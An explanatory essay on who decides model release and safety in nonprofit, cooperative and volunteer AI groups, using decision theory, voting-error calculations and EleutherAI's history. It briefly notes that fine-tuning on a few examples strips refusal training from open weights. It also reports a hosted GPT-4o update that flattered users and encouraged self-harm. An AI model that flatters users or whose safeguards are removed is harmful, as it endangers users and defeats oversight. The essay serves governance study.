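# Who decides on model release and safety in nonprofit and member-owned AI organisations

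## What a release decision is and who can hold it

Commercial companies build most of the well-known artificial intelligence (AI) models, and their managers decide what to offer and when. Other models come from volunteers who organise online, research nonprofits, member-owned cooperatives, or companies controlled by nonprofits. All of these organisations must decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and they divide that authority differently among volunteers, members, paid staff and boards.

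Such groups have mattered most in the open release of models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and finds that the most open ones came mainly from smaller organisations with openness as a founding aim. Its examples include EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, and BigScience, a research community of over 1,000 people. Large companies tended to keep their systems more closed in those years, though several commercial developers, including OpenAI, have since published models for anyone to download.

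A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Release means making a model usable outside the group that built it, whether or not the group shares the weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats a release decision as a choice about whether a component becomes available and to whom, and separates this from access, which also depends on resources and ease of use. For example, a large model can be free to download but useless to someone without the hardware to run it, and a simple chat page can let people with few technical skills use a closed model.

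### The stages of release

Six decisions determine how widely a model is available: whether to train it, use it internally, give chosen outsiders limited access, host it for the public, publish its weights, and withdraw it. An organisation can assign each one to different people.

A group settles part of the safety question when it decides to train a model, because it chooses the model's size and training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that users cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. It is less clear how far developers can rely on this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering the training data sharply reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments but did little in another. A group can always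 abandon a training run and delete the result, but it cannot recover the money, and it may not discover poor filtering until the end of a long run.

Internal use is the easiest decision to reverse, since the group controls every copy and can stop using the model. Limited access is reversible only while the model stays on the group's own servers, because the group can then revoke a tester's account. Once it sends the weights to testers, it depends on their good faith because, as Solaiman notes, it cannot fully monitor whether they pass the files on. Stability AI planned to release its image model Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, starting with hosted access, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

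Hosting a model for the public exposes it to far more people but leaves the developer in control of the machine. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. That model had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues made the comparison.

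Withdrawing a hosted model ends its use, whereas withdrawing published weights only removes the official copy. This makes the model harder to find, but every existing copy still works.

A developer can move through these stages slowly. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar approach for medium-risk models and give the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more users got hosted access, and the weights were released last, after safety evaluations. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, is one of the two organisations behind the framework, so the example should be read with some caution.

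### Why nobody can recall published weights

Model weights are a file, and a downloaded copy works without any further contact with the group that published it. The publisher has no server to switch off or account to close, and it cannot see who runs the model. If it finds a fault, it can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Safeguards also do not reliably hold once users can download a model. A user can delete a filter outside the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is more durable, but users can often undo it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. One capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, so other users don't need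 the skill to do it themselves.

Publishing weights also has benefits, so its risks do not show that it is usually a mistake. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a hosted one does not allow, and people can run it on private data or adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. The added danger also depends on what is already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests before the August 2025 release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical biological knowledge, but other open models of the time performed about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have done less to limit access to that knowledge than its score alone suggests.

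A group that wrongly withholds its model's weights can still publish them next month, losing a month's benefits. Publication is irreversible, so wrongly releasing the weights has no equivalent remedy. Any power over the weights therefore matters much more before publication than after it.

### Four steps of a decision

Economists had a vocabulary for dividing up decisions long before anyone published a language model. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why organisations survive when the people running them do not bear the financial consequences of their choices. They broke a decision into four steps:

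- initiation, the making of proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the carrying out;
- monitoring, the measurement of how the decision-makers performed, with rewards to match.

Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They hypothesise that where managers do not bear the financial risk, surviving organisations give the two to different people. They expected this even of small nonprofits, where one or two people know everything relevant and it would otherwise be more efficient to let them decide alone. For example, a theatre's artistic director picks the performers and runs the productions, but a board appoints and evaluates the director.

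Under Fama and Jensen's scheme, a project lead would propose releasing a model, a board or a vote of members would ratify the proposal, an engineer would upload the files, and somebody would then monitor the results and hold the team to account. The scheme fits model release imperfectly. Fama and Jensen worried about managers who misuse donors' money, whereas most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are outside the organisation. Their scheme also relies on monitoring to discipline managers over time. Monitoring can improve a group's next release, but it cannot undo a bad release of weights, so the group has to rely more on ratification than a theatre does.

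### Formal and real authority

A board may hold the power to ratify and still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In this account, a superior who knows little about a proposal will generally approve it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives real authority to the subordinate who wrote it.

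Their model makes this precise. A superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and a subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. With g(E) as the cost of becoming informed, the superior's expected payoff is

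E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The subordinate has real authority when it understands a proposal and its superior does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose a board understands one release proposal in five (E = 0.2) and the technical team understands nine in ten (e = 0.9). The team's preference then prevails 72% of the time and the board's 20%, although the board has every formal right. In the remaining 8%, neither understands the proposal and there is no release. These numbers are illustrative, but in a case like this the wording of the bylaws may matter little.

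Overload, urgency and having several superiors are among the conditions that make a superior less likely to be well informed about a decision or to intervene in it. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. A board that first hears of a model in the week of its launch is in much the same position. A better-informed and more interventionist board could correct this, but subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects and may share less of what they know.

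### The volunteer with the password

A nonprofit's bylaws might give its board the decision on every release, while only one volunteer, who set up the group's account on a model-hosting site years ago, has the password. On paper, the group has the separation that Fama and Jensen describe, in which the volunteer proposes and implements releases and the board ratifies and monitors them.

If the board votes to delay a model and a volunteer uploads it anyway, the board can expel the volunteer and ask the hosting site to take the files down. But by then others have copies, so the board can no longer stop the release, even though it had the authority to delay it.

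If the board approves publication but the volunteer who holds the account password refuses to upload the model, the board can publish it from a new account, provided that someone else has the weights. The volunteer can therefore publish at any time but can at most delay a release that the board wants. The volunteer also controls withdrawal, because if they stop answering messages, nobody else in the group can take down a faulty model without the hosting site's help.

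This stretches Aghion and Tirole's idea somewhat, since their subordinate gains real authority from knowledge and the volunteer gains it from access. The two often coincide, because the person who handles the files also tends to have run the tests. Access to the weights matters more than the password, because anyone with a copy can publish it from any account. A board that wants its vote to bind therefore has to know who can copy the files and make sure that no single person can do so unnoticed.

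### Legal forms and the last word

An organisation's legal form determines who starts with formal authority. The table shows the usual arrangement for five forms, though bylaws and national law can change the details.

| Legal form | Who has the last word on a release | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated group | Whoever the participants accept as leading the project | Nobody by formal right, though participants can leave |
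| Nonprofit with a self-appointing board | The board | The board itself |
| Membership association | The elected board, or the members where the bylaws reserve the matter to them | The voting members |
| Cooperative | The elected board, or the member-owners where the bylaws say so | The member-owners, normally with one vote each |
| Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The company's directors, subject to any powers the nonprofit keeps | The nonprofit's board |

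In most countries, an unincorporated group is not a legal person, so an individual or a host institution has to own its accounts and sign for its computing time. That owner may have rights against the hosting site that the group lacks, even if the participants never chose the owner as a leader.

Nonprofits often have self-appointing boards because they have no shareholders. Nobody can buy a nonprofit and dismiss its managers, and Fama and Jensen argue that a board full of insiders would therefore give donors little protection. For this reason, nonprofit boards include few voting employees, and existing members often approve new members. This keeps staff from controlling their own supervisors, but it also leaves contributors and users with no vote on who sits on the board.

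Associations and cooperatives give their members that vote, but it matters only if members use it. Fama and Jensen cite a study of American savings institutions, where customers were nominally in charge. The study found that four depositors in total attended the annual meetings of two associations in more than a decade.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. That duty alone does not give a nonprofit control of the company. In an ordinary start-up, venture capital investors take seats on the board and often hold enough votes to control it (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). A nonprofit parent changes this only if it keeps the power to choose the directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI.

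Within any of these forms, the volunteers and the voting members may be different people. The AI Alliance, a pair of linked American nonprofits that support open AI projects, separates the two in its rules. A "collaborator" is any individual who contributes to a project in nearly any substantive way, while a "member" is an organisation that has committed to being an anchor sponsor and takes part in overall governance. Someone who wrote most of a project's code could therefore have no vote, even though a sponsor that wrote none of it could have one. Such a volunteer has influence by being hard to replace and free to leave.

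### Six rights for comparing organisations

Titles such as "board", "lead" and "committee" cover very different powers, so it is more useful to ask who holds each of six decision rights:

- to propose that a model move to a further stage of release;
- to review it, which means seeing the evidence and giving an opinion that others must hear;
- to approve it, so that nothing happens without a yes;
- to block it, so that a no stops what others support;
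- to withdraw a model already released;
- to remove the people who hold the other rights.

A safety committee may review releases without having the power to approve them, though the two roles are easily confused. Fama and Jensen mention a similar arrangement in Catholic parish councils, which discuss the use of resources but only advise the clergy. Approval also differs from a right to block. If the board never gets round to considering a release, the model stays unreleased where board approval is required, but can be released where the board only has a right to block.

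The AI Alliance's default licensing terms make it easier to release a model permissively than with restrictions. Its boards or their delegates must approve the addition of any project that the Alliance itself runs, and project leaders then make day-to-day decisions. The standard licence for model weights is Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use. The rules contain no separate approval step for publishing the weights, so a project leader can release them under this licence without asking permission. A project that wants different terms, for example because of a concern about safe use, needs an exception from the board or its delegates.

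The right to withdraw a model loses most of its value once the weights are public. The right to remove people is even slower to use, and dismissing someone can't undo a release. It has its effect before release, by influencing a project leader who knows that the board or the members could dismiss them.

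## How the number of people who must agree changes the risk of error

An organisation that lets several people approve a release must decide how many of them have to agree. It can let any one of them release a model, require a majority, or require all of them to agree. The more people who must agree, the fewer harmful models the organisation will release, but the more safe ones it will block.

A majority or unanimity rule binds only if no single person can publish the weights alone.

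### Three rules for the same group

Suppose n people each judge whether a model is safe, and each is independently wrong with probability q. If any one of them may release the model, a harmful model stays unreleased only when all n judge it correctly, which has probability (1 − q)^n. The group therefore releases it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. If all must agree to release it, the group releases a harmful model only when everyone is wrong, which has probability q^n.

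Both are special cases of a rule that requires k yes votes. Such a group releases a harmful model when at least k people misjudge it:

P(harmful model released) = Σ C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. The group blocks a safe model when at least n − k + 1 people wrongly vote no, so the same sum, started at j = n − k + 1, gives that probability. With five people who are each wrong one time in five, the results are:

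| Rule | Harmful model released | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may release (k = 1) | 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672 | 0.2^5 = 0.0003 |
| A majority must agree (k = 3) | 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 = 0.058 | 0.058 |
| All must agree (k = 5) | 0.2^5 = 0.0003 | 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672 |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared the two extremes as ways of organising an economy. In a "polyarchy", any one of several decision-makers can accept a project. In a "hierarchy", each level must approve a project before the next considers it. In an earlier version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) analysed two reviewers who each approve a project with probability p. The polyarchy accepts the project with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that the reviewers disagree, so choosing between the two systems means deciding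 whether to accept a project when they do.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study the any-one rule in a group whose members all mean well. Each person estimates an initiative's value to everyone, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides for the whole group. They call the resulting excess of bad initiatives the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

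In this model, the chance of a mistake depends on how bad the initiative is. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the initiative's true value is −1, one person goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so 58% of the time. At a true value of −2, the figure for five people falls to 11%. The curse therefore matters most for AI models whose harm is hard to see.

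A veto creates the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others support. For the same reason, the group in the table blocks two thirds of safe models when all must agree.

### What each mistake costs

To choose between the rules, a group needs to know how often harmful models come up and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that 10% of models are harmful, that blocking a safe one costs 1, and that releasing a harmful one costs L. The expected cost per model is then

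- majority: 0.1 × 0.05792 × L + 0.9 × 0.05792 = 0.005792L + 0.052128
- unanimity: 0.1 × 0.00032 × L + 0.9 × 0.67232 = 0.000032L + 0.605088

The two rules are equally good when 0.00576L = 0.55296, which gives L = 96. Unanimity is better than a majority when a harmful release is more than 96 times as bad as blocking a safe model.

Published weights may well pass that threshold, since wrongly blocking them only causes delay, while a harmful release is permanent. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on computers that no authority monitors, and that preventing its use could then become effectively impossible. Hosted access is easier to stop, so a majority may be enough. One body could sensibly use a different rule for each stage of release.

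*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to any number of required votes. With these figures, a four-out-of-five rule releases a harmful model with probability 0.007 and blocks a safe one with probability 0.263. Its expected loss is lower than that of majority or unanimity whenever L is between 36 and 576. At L = 96, its expected loss is 0.30, against 0.61 for either of the others. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds more generally that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not the best available arrangement.

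Raising the requirement from four yes votes to five changes the outcome only for models that get exactly four. Among those, there are 576 safe models for every harmful one, so blocking them all makes sense only if releasing a harmful model is more than 576 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

Even among models that all five people approve, there is one harmful model for every 9,216 safe ones. If a harmful release does more than 9,216 times as much harm as a safe release does good, the group should not release any model on these five people's approval alone. Sah and Stiglitz exclude this case by assuming that some voting rule is always worth using. That assumption is reasonable for business projects but less so for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

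Better judgement reduces the need for strict rules. If each person is wrong one time in ten, a majority remains the best rule until L reaches 81, instead of 36. The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the result is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A board that is told only that a committee voted to approve does not know how close the vote was.

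### When the judgements are not independent

All these figures assume that people make their mistakes separately. Suppose instead that half the time the five share a single judgement, and that they judge independently the other half. Under unanimity, the probability of releasing a harmful model becomes

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.10.

That is about 300 times the earlier figure under the same rule, because half the time all five votes reflect one opinion. Adding more people barely helps, because the cases where everyone shares an opinion contribute 0.10 to the risk however many people vote. Two people who judge independently and must both agree release a harmful model with probability 0.04 and block a safe one with probability 0.36, compared with 0.10 and 0.44 for this group of five.

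The threshold of 96 stays the same because every rule gives the same result in the shared half. But a yes is now weaker evidence that a model is safe, since the models that all five members approve include one harmful model for about every 51 safe ones, instead of one for every 9,216. If a harmful release does 96 times as much harm as a safe release does good, the group would do better to release nothing than to use either a majority or unanimity. Unanimity is never the best option in this example, because releasing nothing becomes the better choice long before the harm is great enough to justify requiring the fifth vote.

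*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that votes can be correlated because people deliberate, vote strategically or rely on common sources of information. Common information is probably the most serious problem in a release decision. If five people read the same safety report and the testers missed a dangerous capability, all five are likely to miss it too. A second set of tests by a different team would help more than five more readers of the first report.

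Letting one person hold several posts has a similar effect. If one person has two of the five votes, a unanimous vote reflects only four judgements, and the probability of releasing a harmful model rises from 0.0003 to 0.0016. A person with three of the votes decides every majority vote alone and is wrong one time in five. Requiring separate bodies to approve a release also combines fewer judgements than votes if the bodies share members, as OpenAI's two boards do.

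*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far votes overlapped in a panel of nine language models that labelled items with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items (51 in total), where independence would predict fewer than one. About half of these shared mistakes came from applying the label "contradiction" too often. Human reviewers may differ more from one another than these models did, but the study shows that a unanimous panel can be misleading.

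Groups with the same correlation between votes can have different error rates. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses voters who each separately follow an opinion leader with probability π. If the leader is as accurate as everyone else, the correlation between any two votes is π². With π = 0.71, the correlation is 0.5, the same as in the example above. But the probability that five such voters release a harmful model is 0.05 under unanimity, compared with 0.10 in that example, and 0.18 under majority rule, compared with 0.13. Unanimity protects better against a leader whom people sometimes ignore than against a flawed report that everyone reads.

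*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Ladha in which negative dependence between groups of voters makes a majority more accurate, even when some voters are poorly informed. This is a reason to choose release panel members who tend to miss different things, such as a security specialist and someone who works with the model's likely users.

### How people respond to the rule

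The formulas treat each person's error rate as fixed, but people talk before they vote. Discussion can reduce errors when one person has found a flaw that the others missed. It can also spread a confident person's mistake to the whole group, especially where the group decides by consensus and objectors feel pressure to give way. Asking everyone to write down a verdict before the discussion would keep their judgments partly independent while still letting them exchange views.

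The rule can also affect how carefully each person reviews a model. Sah and Stiglitz find that reviewers set a higher bar when one yes is enough, partly because nobody will recheck their decision. In a hierarchy they set a lower bar, because each can rely on the other. If a unanimity rule made five reviewers less careful, so that each missed 40% of harmful models, the group would release a harmful one with probability 0.4^5, or about 0.01, which is 32 times the figure in the table.

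Their 1988 paper shows that different rules can produce the same error rates, but only in a simple setting where each reviewer receives one good or bad signal and either follows it or does the opposite. This setting does not include reviewers who sign without reading.

Proposers may also respond to the voting rule by withdrawing a bad proposal before the vote. If they withdrew half of the harmful models and none of the safe ones, there would be fewer harmful models left to catch, so unanimity would become better than a majority only at a cost of 192, instead of 96. A strict rule can also discourage people from proposing safe models. Voting records don't include models that were never proposed, so a group that approves nearly everything may have either a careless panel or very cautious proposers.

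Reviews take time as well. Sah and Stiglitz compare a committee, whose members all review a project at once, with a hierarchy, whose levels review it in turn and stop at the first rejection. With the figures used here, a five-level hierarchy needs an average of 3.2 reviews per model, while a five-member committee needs five. But a safe model must pass all five levels before release, so if each review takes a week, a hierarchy releases it four weeks later than a committee would.

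Delay matters most when a released model is causing harm. Shutting down a hosted model by mistake interrupts service for some hours, while leaving a harmful one running could do far more damage, so it makes sense to let any one of several people switch it off.

### Remedies for the unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act or block alone should do so less readily, enough that the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting or blocking. They suggest three ways to achieve this.

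One option is to share evidence and reasoning until everyone agrees. This is the obvious first step, but people often still disagree after a full briefing, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share widely.

Another approach is for each person to discount their own judgement. A volunteer tempted to release a model alone should estimate the value of releasing it on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In the paper's worked example, a person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could. Someone considering a veto should make the opposite adjustment. According to the paper, few people can do such calculations in practice.

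The last is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". People can defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only when they expect that a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year. In the paper's five-person model, a majority vote does almost as well as someone who knows the true value. But the model assumes that people's errors are independent, so a real vote would probably do worse.

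It is also unclear who should vote. Giving a vote only to those who could carry out the release would exclude people who stopped working on a model because they thought it harmful, which would make release more likely. The effect could be large in a volunteer group, where people who object can easily leave.

The main objection, which Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, is that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online forum post, argues that loyalty, punishment and fear of standing out still hold people back, so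 a further norm of conformity would mostly slow progress. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology.

A lone dissenter who ran separate tests may know more than four colleagues who read the same summary, so the objection is a good reason to protect dissent. It is a weaker reason to let the dissenter publish the model's weights, because a volunteer can argue for or against a release in public without uploading the model.

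Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but argues that institutions often already limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because many later stages exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. On this reasoning, one person could safely approve limited testing that others will review, but no one person should decide to publish model weights, because no later check can undo the release.

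### When another group may release a similar model

A strict rule binds only the group that adopts it. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to national law, the curse recurs between countries, and the most optimistic country decides. The same happens between AI developers. If ten groups each had an equally harmful model and each required a majority of its five members to approve release, the probability of at least one release would be 45%, assuming independent judgements. If every group required unanimity, the probability would be 0.3%.

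Developers sometimes defend a release by arguing that another group will publish a similar model anyway. If they are right, releasing a dangerous model does less additional harm, but blocking a safe one also loses less benefit. If the other group is equally likely to publish either kind, the two effects cancel out and the threshold between majority and unanimity remains 96.

A competent rival strengthens the case for caution. Suppose the rival would publish an equivalent safe model with probability 0.8 and a harmful one with probability 0.2, and that a second copy adds no further benefit or harm. Blocking a safe model then causes an average loss of only 0.2, while releasing a harmful one still causes an average loss of 0.8L. Unanimity becomes better than a majority at L = 24, provided the rival runs its own tests and does not just follow the first group's decision.

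## Volunteer groups: the people running a project decide

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server. Its volunteers wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had recently announced but not released. By February 2022 they had published several models, each the largest of its kind that anyone could download at the time. EleutherAI had not yet incorporated and had no voting members, so whoever was running the project made the release decisions. In 2023 it became a nonprofit institute with paid staff and a board.

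### One student's copy of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, who founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao, had already faced a release decision alone. In early 2019 OpenAI was withholding the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of misuse. Leahy, then a computer science undergraduate in Munich, trained his own copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that this took 200 hours and €600–800. Google gave him free computing power without asking for formal qualifications. He had already published a model that was smaller than his copy but slightly larger than any version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released.

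On 6 June 2019 Leahy said he would publish the full model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He invited objections from everyone but judged them alone. An hour's conversation with three people from OpenAI did not persuade him. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, and announced on 13 June that he would withhold the model. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he stood by most of his original arguments, but he now thought that developers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a truly dangerous model.

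Withholding this model did little for safety, because it was much worse than OpenAI's. On one standard text-prediction test, where lower is better, it scored 43.79 and OpenAI's scored 18.67. Leahy admitted in *Addendum* that he had not properly evaluated the model before announcing it, and that OpenAI had helped him find out how weak it was. He doubted it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model.

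Leahy asked others before he acted and so avoided the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides for everyone. But his restraint did not bind anyone else, and later in 2019 a group at Brown University trained its own copy of GPT-2 and published the weights before OpenAI had released the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy of delay relied on the model being difficult to replicate.

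### From an idea to a release

After the GPT-2 project ended, Leahy still had free access to many of Google's specialised AI chips, and a few volunteers used them to start work on a language model called GPT-Neo (EleutherAI, 2021). The group therefore depended from the beginning on resources that came through one founder.

Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that once the group's server had grown, anyone could join and start a project. A person with an idea often ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers if others showed interest. When the plan was clear enough, the team could ask for a share of the group's computing power and might get its own discussion channel. Someone announced the finished project to the whole server if EleutherAI had played a significant part in it.

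In this process, a team needed other people's agreement only to use the shared computing power. Phang and colleagues do not identify who approved its use. Small projects could do without it, but nobody could train a model with billions of parameters on a home computer. Whoever allocated the machines could therefore stop a team from training a large model. They had much less power over a finished model, because the team already had the files.

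EleutherAI's process has no separate review between finishing a model and announcing it. Phang and colleagues write that the group gave "serious consideration" to releasing its major work, but they point to published explanations of its releases rather than a procedure. The group relied on community norms for everything else people shared on the server. Contributors also had no formal way to put a release to a vote, since EleutherAI had "no formal notion of 'membership'" and anyone who considered themselves a member was one.

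Volunteers could also delay a project unintentionally. Phang and colleagues report that people who joined enthusiastically sometimes drifted away or didn't deliver what they had promised. One person losing interest could stall a release that nobody opposed.

### Who could publish or withhold each model

EleutherAI's histories record who announced its main language models but not who approved them.

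| Model | Release of the weights | Who announced it | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) | March 2021 | Sid Black | The weights had been in storage for months |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | June 2021 | Ben Wang | The code was outside EleutherAI's main account |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (20 billion) | February 2022 | Sid Black | The group had promised a supplier, and later the public, that it would publish |

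The volunteers were slow to release GPT-Neo because they regarded the two models as practice for larger ones and, by their own account, forgot about them. Safety played no part in the delay. When Black announced the release, he wrote that the weights had been "sitting around on our hard drives for ages", which suggests that several people had copies. EleutherAI admitted that it had not expected people to care much about such small models, but the models soon passed 100,000 downloads.

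A smaller team, Wang and a few others, trained GPT-J on spare chips while the rest of the group waited for hardware. They used new code, which they kept in a separate repository. Wang could probably have published the model even if other EleutherAI volunteers had objected. Those volunteers could have refused to promote it or host a demonstration, but neither would have kept the weights private.

Before training GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI gave up much of its freedom to withhold the model. In January 2021 Stella Biderman, a mathematician who later became EleutherAI's executive director, announced a deal with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power. CoreWeave would provide the processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company publicly, produce a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. Biderman said the group had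 planned to publish them anyway. It is unclear whether the deal was legally binding, but withholding the model later would have broken a promise to the company that owned the processors.

Training began in late 2021, after the team had made its final checks and received no "dissenting responses", as EleutherAI put it in a later history. Silence in a chat channel is weak evidence of agreement, because people may be asleep or have stopped reading. EleutherAI does not say in that history how long the team waited for objections or whose objections would have counted.

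In February 2022 Black announced that people could use the model immediately through a commercial hosting service and download the weights a week later. That week could have served as a trial, since the hosting service could still withdraw the model, but EleutherAI had already announced the date and felt "stuck with it". The volunteers spent the week finishing their evaluations and writing the technical paper. They discovered that the original announcement had understated the model's performance because of a software bug. With a more dangerous model, such a mistake could have been serious, because the group would have committed to publishing the model while underestimating what it could do.

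No account of these releases mentions a vote or a formal sign-off. Any volunteer with a copy of a model could have published it, so in practice the group came close to letting any one person release a model.

### The case for release and its limit

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, presents release as a way to improve safety. Some research requires direct access to a large model's internal workings, and few academics could afford to train one. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of a similar size would not cause one either. It wanted researchers to study these models before more dangerous ones appeared.

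The group also thought that secrecy would achieve little. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had shown that the method was simple and worked. EleutherAI attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release to that paper. Well-funded organisations could now build their own versions, and if volunteers with donated computers could do it, so could almost anyone. EleutherAI added that restricting language models would not solve the wider problem of online manipulation, and compared them to the photo-editing program Photoshop, which nobody had banned.

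These arguments are stronger for some dangers than for others. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, Leahy said that EleutherAI's greatest contribution would be to give access to "low-resource users, especially academics". A free download also helps scammers who could not afford to train a model. EleutherAI answered that the worst 1% of malicious users probably cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them. It gave no data for these percentages. If many small fraudsters did most of the damage, withholding the weights would have been more useful.

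The same post said EleutherAI would not release a "truly unprecedentedly large model", such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. After leaving to found the company Conjecture, Leahy described the limit more broadly, saying EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art or was of unprecedented size. He also said EleutherAI had never had a policy of publishing everything.

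All of the group's releases were within this limit if it was measured against the best models anywhere. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public language model when it came out, but GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was almost nine times its size. A quadrillion parameters is more than 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the example gives no guidance on a model two or ten times GPT-3's size, where a dispute would have been much more likely. Leahy's later version is stricter because it would exclude any model larger than its predecessors.

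EleutherAI's written limit was closer to a statement of intent than a rule. It had no threshold or test of what a model could do, and nobody was responsible for applying it. EleutherAI also warned that its post did not represent all its members' views. The limit depended on what other developers had built, so it would rise whenever a company trained a larger model, even if nobody had learned how to make such models safe.

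### Freeman's argument about informal groups

Jo Freeman, an American political scientist and feminist activist, analysed groups like this in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an early 1970s essay about women's liberation groups that rejected formal leadership. She argued that every group has some structure, because people who work together differ in their skills, free time and friendships, and some will always have more influence than others. A group can only choose whether to make its structure explicit.

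If a group does not set explicit rules, Freeman continued, only a few people know how it makes decisions. They are usually friends who talk outside meetings, and they need not be plotting anything. But because the group claims to have no leaders, nobody has the right to remove them or demand an explanation. Journalists still want someone to quote, so they choose spokespeople the group never elected. Freeman's remedies included delegating specific tasks to named people, making them answerable to the group, rotating jobs, and sharing information and resources widely.

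EleutherAI fits her account of leadership well. Leahy brought the first computing power, wrote the public case for release and spoke to the press. When he stepped down, he wrote that he was "handing full control and responsibility for EleutherAI to my trusted friends", in a statement EleutherAI published in 2023. He evidently believed he controlled the group, although it had no formal members who could have elected him or chosen his successors.

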